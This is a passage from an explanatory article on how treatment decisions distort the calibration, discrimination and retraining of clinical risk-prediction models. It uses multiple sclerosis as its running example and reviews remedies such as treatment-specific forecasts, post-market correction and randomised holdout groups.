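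Her neurologist also has to consider what she would receive in the trial. Her 30% risk makes her a useful participant, but it is above her 20% threshold for treatment, so in the placebo arm she would go two years without a drug she should probably have. A trial could instead compare the new drug with an existing one, but it would need more participants. If the existing drug halved her risk to 15%, and the new one cut that by a further 30%, a trial of people like her would need about 858 participants per arm. A placebo trial of a drug that cut their untreated risk by 30% would need about 364 per arm.

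## What treatment does to a forecast's calibration

The example patient's forecast of 30% is her risk of progression if she stays untreated. If her neurologist starts a drug that halves this risk, it becomes 15%, and her outcome is no longer a fair test of the forecast. Across many patients, effective treatment can make a well-calibrated model appear to overestimate risk. Retraining the model in the usual way, on observed outcomes, can then make it underestimate the risk for untreated patients.

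### How a useful forecast comes to look wrong

Suppose a clinic adopts Model A, whose forecasts match what happens to untreated patients, and gives everyone with a risk above 20% a drug that halves that risk. The table shows the 300 invented patients, 100 in each row.

| Patients' history | Forecast | Treated after the clinic adopts the model | Progress if nobody is treated | Progress after the clinic adopts the model |
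|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | No | 10 | 10 |
| Moderate | 30% | Yes | 30 | 15 |
| Severe | 60% | Yes | 60 | 30 |
| **c-statistic** | | | **0.75** | **0.65** |

The clinic has prevented 45 progressions. But anyone who compared forecasts with outcomes without accounting for treatment would conclude that the model overestimates most patients' risk by a factor of two. Its discrimination also looks worse, because treatment has narrowed the gap between the groups. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call such a model a victim of its own success and warn that clinicians may stop using it.

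If developers retrained the model on these outcomes without accounting for treatment, it would forecast a 15% risk for patients with a moderate history. Later patients like the one in the example would then go untreated, and 30 in every 100 would progress. Another round of retraining would bring the forecast back to 30%. Every second group of patients would miss a treatment worth 50 units per 100 patients.

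Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, show mathematically that repeated retraining can settle on one forecast or alternate between two, depending on how sharply treatment responds to the forecast. The strict 20% cut-off causes the alternation in this example. If neurologists instead treated nobody with a forecast of 10%, everybody with a forecast of 30%, and a steadily rising share in between, successive forecasts for the moderate group would run 30%, 15%, 26%, 18% and eventually settle at about 21%.

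At that point the model is calibrated again, since 57% of the group get the drug and 21% progress. But the 21% is an average over treated and untreated people, so it doesn't describe anyone's risk with or without the drug, and 43% of the group don't get a drug they should have. As Liley and colleagues point out, a stable forecast does not guarantee the best outcomes.

Treatment can affect a forecast's calibration before a clinic has any model, because doctors treated many of the patients in the training records, often the ones who seemed likely to get worse. Unless developers account for this, their model estimates the risk under past care. The EBDiMS calculator largely avoids the problem because its records come from untreated people.

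### Forecasts that make themselves come true

If doctors leave patients like the example patient untreated because Model B forecasts a 15% risk of progression, 30 in every 100 progress, and anyone who compares the forecast with outcomes can see the error. Errors are harder to find when doctors withhold care from people with a poor prognosis.

Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model estimates that a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant has a 9% chance of survival. The hospital does not offer ECMO below 10%, so the patient is refused it and dies. Other transplant patients are refused for the same reason, and after retraining, the model estimates a 0% chance of survival for such patients. ECMO might have improved enough by then to save some of them, but the hospital's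 records would contain no survivors to show it.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's discrimination can even improve while its use harms patients. In the paper's example, a cancer centre gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage disease but wants to treat fewer people. It builds a model that forecasts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then reserves treatment for patients with the best forecasts. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who benefit most.

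In an invented example, 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months, with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it. If a new policy withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more of them die within six months, yet the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

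Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in discrimination means in a simple setting. Before the model, doctors treated either everyone or no one. The model divides patients into two groups, and as a result doctors treat only one of them.

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If discrimination rises | If discrimination falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
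| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor prognosis | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor prognosis | No one | Harm | Benefit |

Real clinics rarely meet these assumptions, because MS specialists already treat some patients and not others. The researchers offer the table as a way to look for harm after the fact, not as a substitute for a trial.

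They also prove that a model calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has done nothing useful for treatment decisions. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for people the treatment didn't affect. A loss of calibration can therefore be a good sign, though it may also mean that the clinic now sees different patients. FDA and European Medicines Agency guidance on monitoring AI concentrates on predictive performance, which the researchers consider insufficient to catch this kind of harm.

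### Why conformal coverage can fail

Conformal coverage depends on new patients resembling the held-out ones, and treatment can make them differ. In the earlier brain-volume example, a margin of 20 ml gave 90% coverage. Suppose the held-out patients were untreated, and new patients take a drug that preserves an extra 10 ml of brain tissue over the two years. If the model's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, coverage falls to about 79%.

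Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) show in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* that this loss of coverage can be no larger than the total variation distance between the old and new populations. That distance is the largest difference between the two populations in the probability of any event. If it is 15 percentage points, an interval built for 90% coverage still covers at least 75% of new patients.

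Developers can restore coverage by recalculating the margin from patients seen after the model came into use. If they also retrain the model, treatment may change again, and with it the patient population. Mahrous and Di Pietro show that once this feedback reaches a certain limit, no amount of data can guarantee coverage unless the model sometimes gives sets that include every possible answer. Below that limit, coverage is achievable but requires more data than it would without feedback, about four times as much at half the limit and 100 times as much at nine-tenths. In a clinic, the feedback would be strongest if the drug had a large effect and many patients were close to the treatment threshold.

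Their most realistic test used credit records with simulated reactions from borrowers. As the reactions grew stronger, ordinary intervals fell well below 90% coverage, while recalculated ones stayed close to 90% but became wider. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) also used credit data in *Performative Risk Control* to test a more cautious approach, which relaxes a decision cut-off in small steps and collects new outcomes after each one. Users have to assume an upper limit on how strongly outcomes react to the cut-off, and nobody has established such a limit for MS.

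Even if the new interval restores coverage, it may not help the neurologist decide whether to treat. It describes brain volume under the clinic's current pattern of treatment, but the neurologist wants to know what would happen to this patient without the drug.

### Drift in practice

Models also lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to their use, as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model trained on emergency department records from 2016 and 2017 and run on records from the next six years. Its AUROC was 0.860 in the training data and averaged 0.875 afterwards. But the average daily error in the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42, with most of the deterioration between 2020 and 2022. Some increase was inevitable because the 0.04 was measured on the training data.

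*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports that forecasts differed from observed frequencies by an average of 5.2 percentage points when the model was never retrained and 3.1 points when it was retrained weekly. Both studies tested models on past records, so no clinician acted on the forecasts and the measured drift involved no feedback. Retraining can safely correct this kind of drift.

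According to the review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, few studies tracked a model for more than a year. The review also reported that loss of calibration over one to three years appeared common, although one model stayed stable for about three years.

Once a model is in use, it is hard to tell whether its forecasts look wrong because treatment changed the outcomes or because the model predicts poorly. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a test of a widely used commercial sepsis model in 38,455 hospital stays, where its AUROC was only 0.63 and it flagged 33% of sepsis cases. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that results like this could partly reflect successful treatment after alerts, but that is unlikely to be the main explanation. If the model had flagged 80% of the patients heading for sepsis, doctors would have had to prevent nearly nine in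 ten of the flagged cases to lower that figure to 33%. None of these studies isolates the drift caused by acting on forecasts.

### Remedies and what they assume

The simplest remedy is to recalibrate the model on recent patients. The recalibrated model estimates risk under current care, which is what a manager planning beds needs. It may also suit a neurologist choosing the next visit date for a patient already on treatment. But it produces the misleading 15% when a clinician is deciding whether to treat.

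A better forecast for that decision specifies the assumed treatment. The example patient's neurologist would see a 30% risk if she stays untreated for two years and a 15% risk if she takes the drug throughout. Developers need a sound estimate of the drug's effect to produce the second figure, ideally from randomised trials. If they use ordinary records instead, they have to assume they know all the important reasons why some patients got the drug and others did not. This is particularly difficult in MS, because relapses lead doctors to prescribe stronger drugs, which then affect later relapses.

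Repeat visits add another difficulty. If a drug lowers someone's systolic blood pressure from 140 to 130, a model that includes both the drug's full effect and the new blood pressure at the next visit counts the benefit twice. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which used records from 4 million people in the UK, avoids this by continuing to use the blood pressure from before treatment. An MS model could also count a benefit twice if it included both a drug's full effect and the lower number of relapses that the drug produced.

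A more flexible version of their method handles several treatments through their effects on risk factors such as blood pressure. Its forecasts of cardiovascular risk differed from observed frequencies by about 0.5 percentage points on average. Adding a conventional model for the first visit reduced the difference to 0.1 points. The method assumes that the developers have correctly mapped how each treatment affects the outcome, and that two treatments with the same effect on a risk factor reduce risk equally through that factor. The calibration figures can't confirm these assumptions because they compare forecasts only with outcomes under the treatment people actually had.

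If a clinic records what its clinicians saw and did, analysts can correct the model's apparent performance. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) does this by adding back the outcomes that treatment prevented. In the clinic using Model A, 200 patients had forecasts above 20%, and 45 of them (22.5%) progressed. Without the drug, another 45 would have progressed, so the corrected rate is 45%, which matches their average forecast.

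In the simulations, the model stayed the same, but when using it raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured share of cases it caught was off by about 40%, and the measured share of its alerts that were correct was off by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. It also assumes that each patient gets one forecast and that the model influences clinicians only through alerts, but an MS clinic would probably show a new percentage at every visit.

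A randomised comparison group requires fewer assumptions about treatment. The clinic withholds forecasts for a random group of patients, doctors treat those patients as usual, and developers retrain the model on that group alone. Developers cannot instead use patients who had a forecast but no treatment, because those patients' doctors had reasons not to treat them. The retrained model estimates risk under usual care without forecasts, which equals the untreated risk only if usual care involves no treatment.

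Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, calculated how large such a group should be for a pre-eclampsia risk score. Doctors use the score to help decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The updated score is inaccurate for everyone if the group is too small, but too many women miss the benefit of the score if it is too large. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size was about 10,300, or 2.6%, though the estimate relied partly on synthetic data.

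Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that withholding the score for one group of patients can be more ethical than using it for everyone, because without that group, errors in the updated score would affect all patients. Ansari and colleagues object that withholding a model may put patients at risk once it is part of standard care. A cluster-randomised trial, which gives the model to some clinicians or hospitals and not to others, faces a similar objection, but van Amsterdam and colleagues consider it the best test because it measures whether patients do better.

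A comparison group would be harder to justify in MS, which is much rarer than pregnancy. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give an approximate rule that the best group size grows with the square root of the population. If everything else were the same, a population of 4,000 would need a group of about 1,000, or a quarter of all patients. Neurologists might also be using different drugs by the time the two-year outcomes were known.
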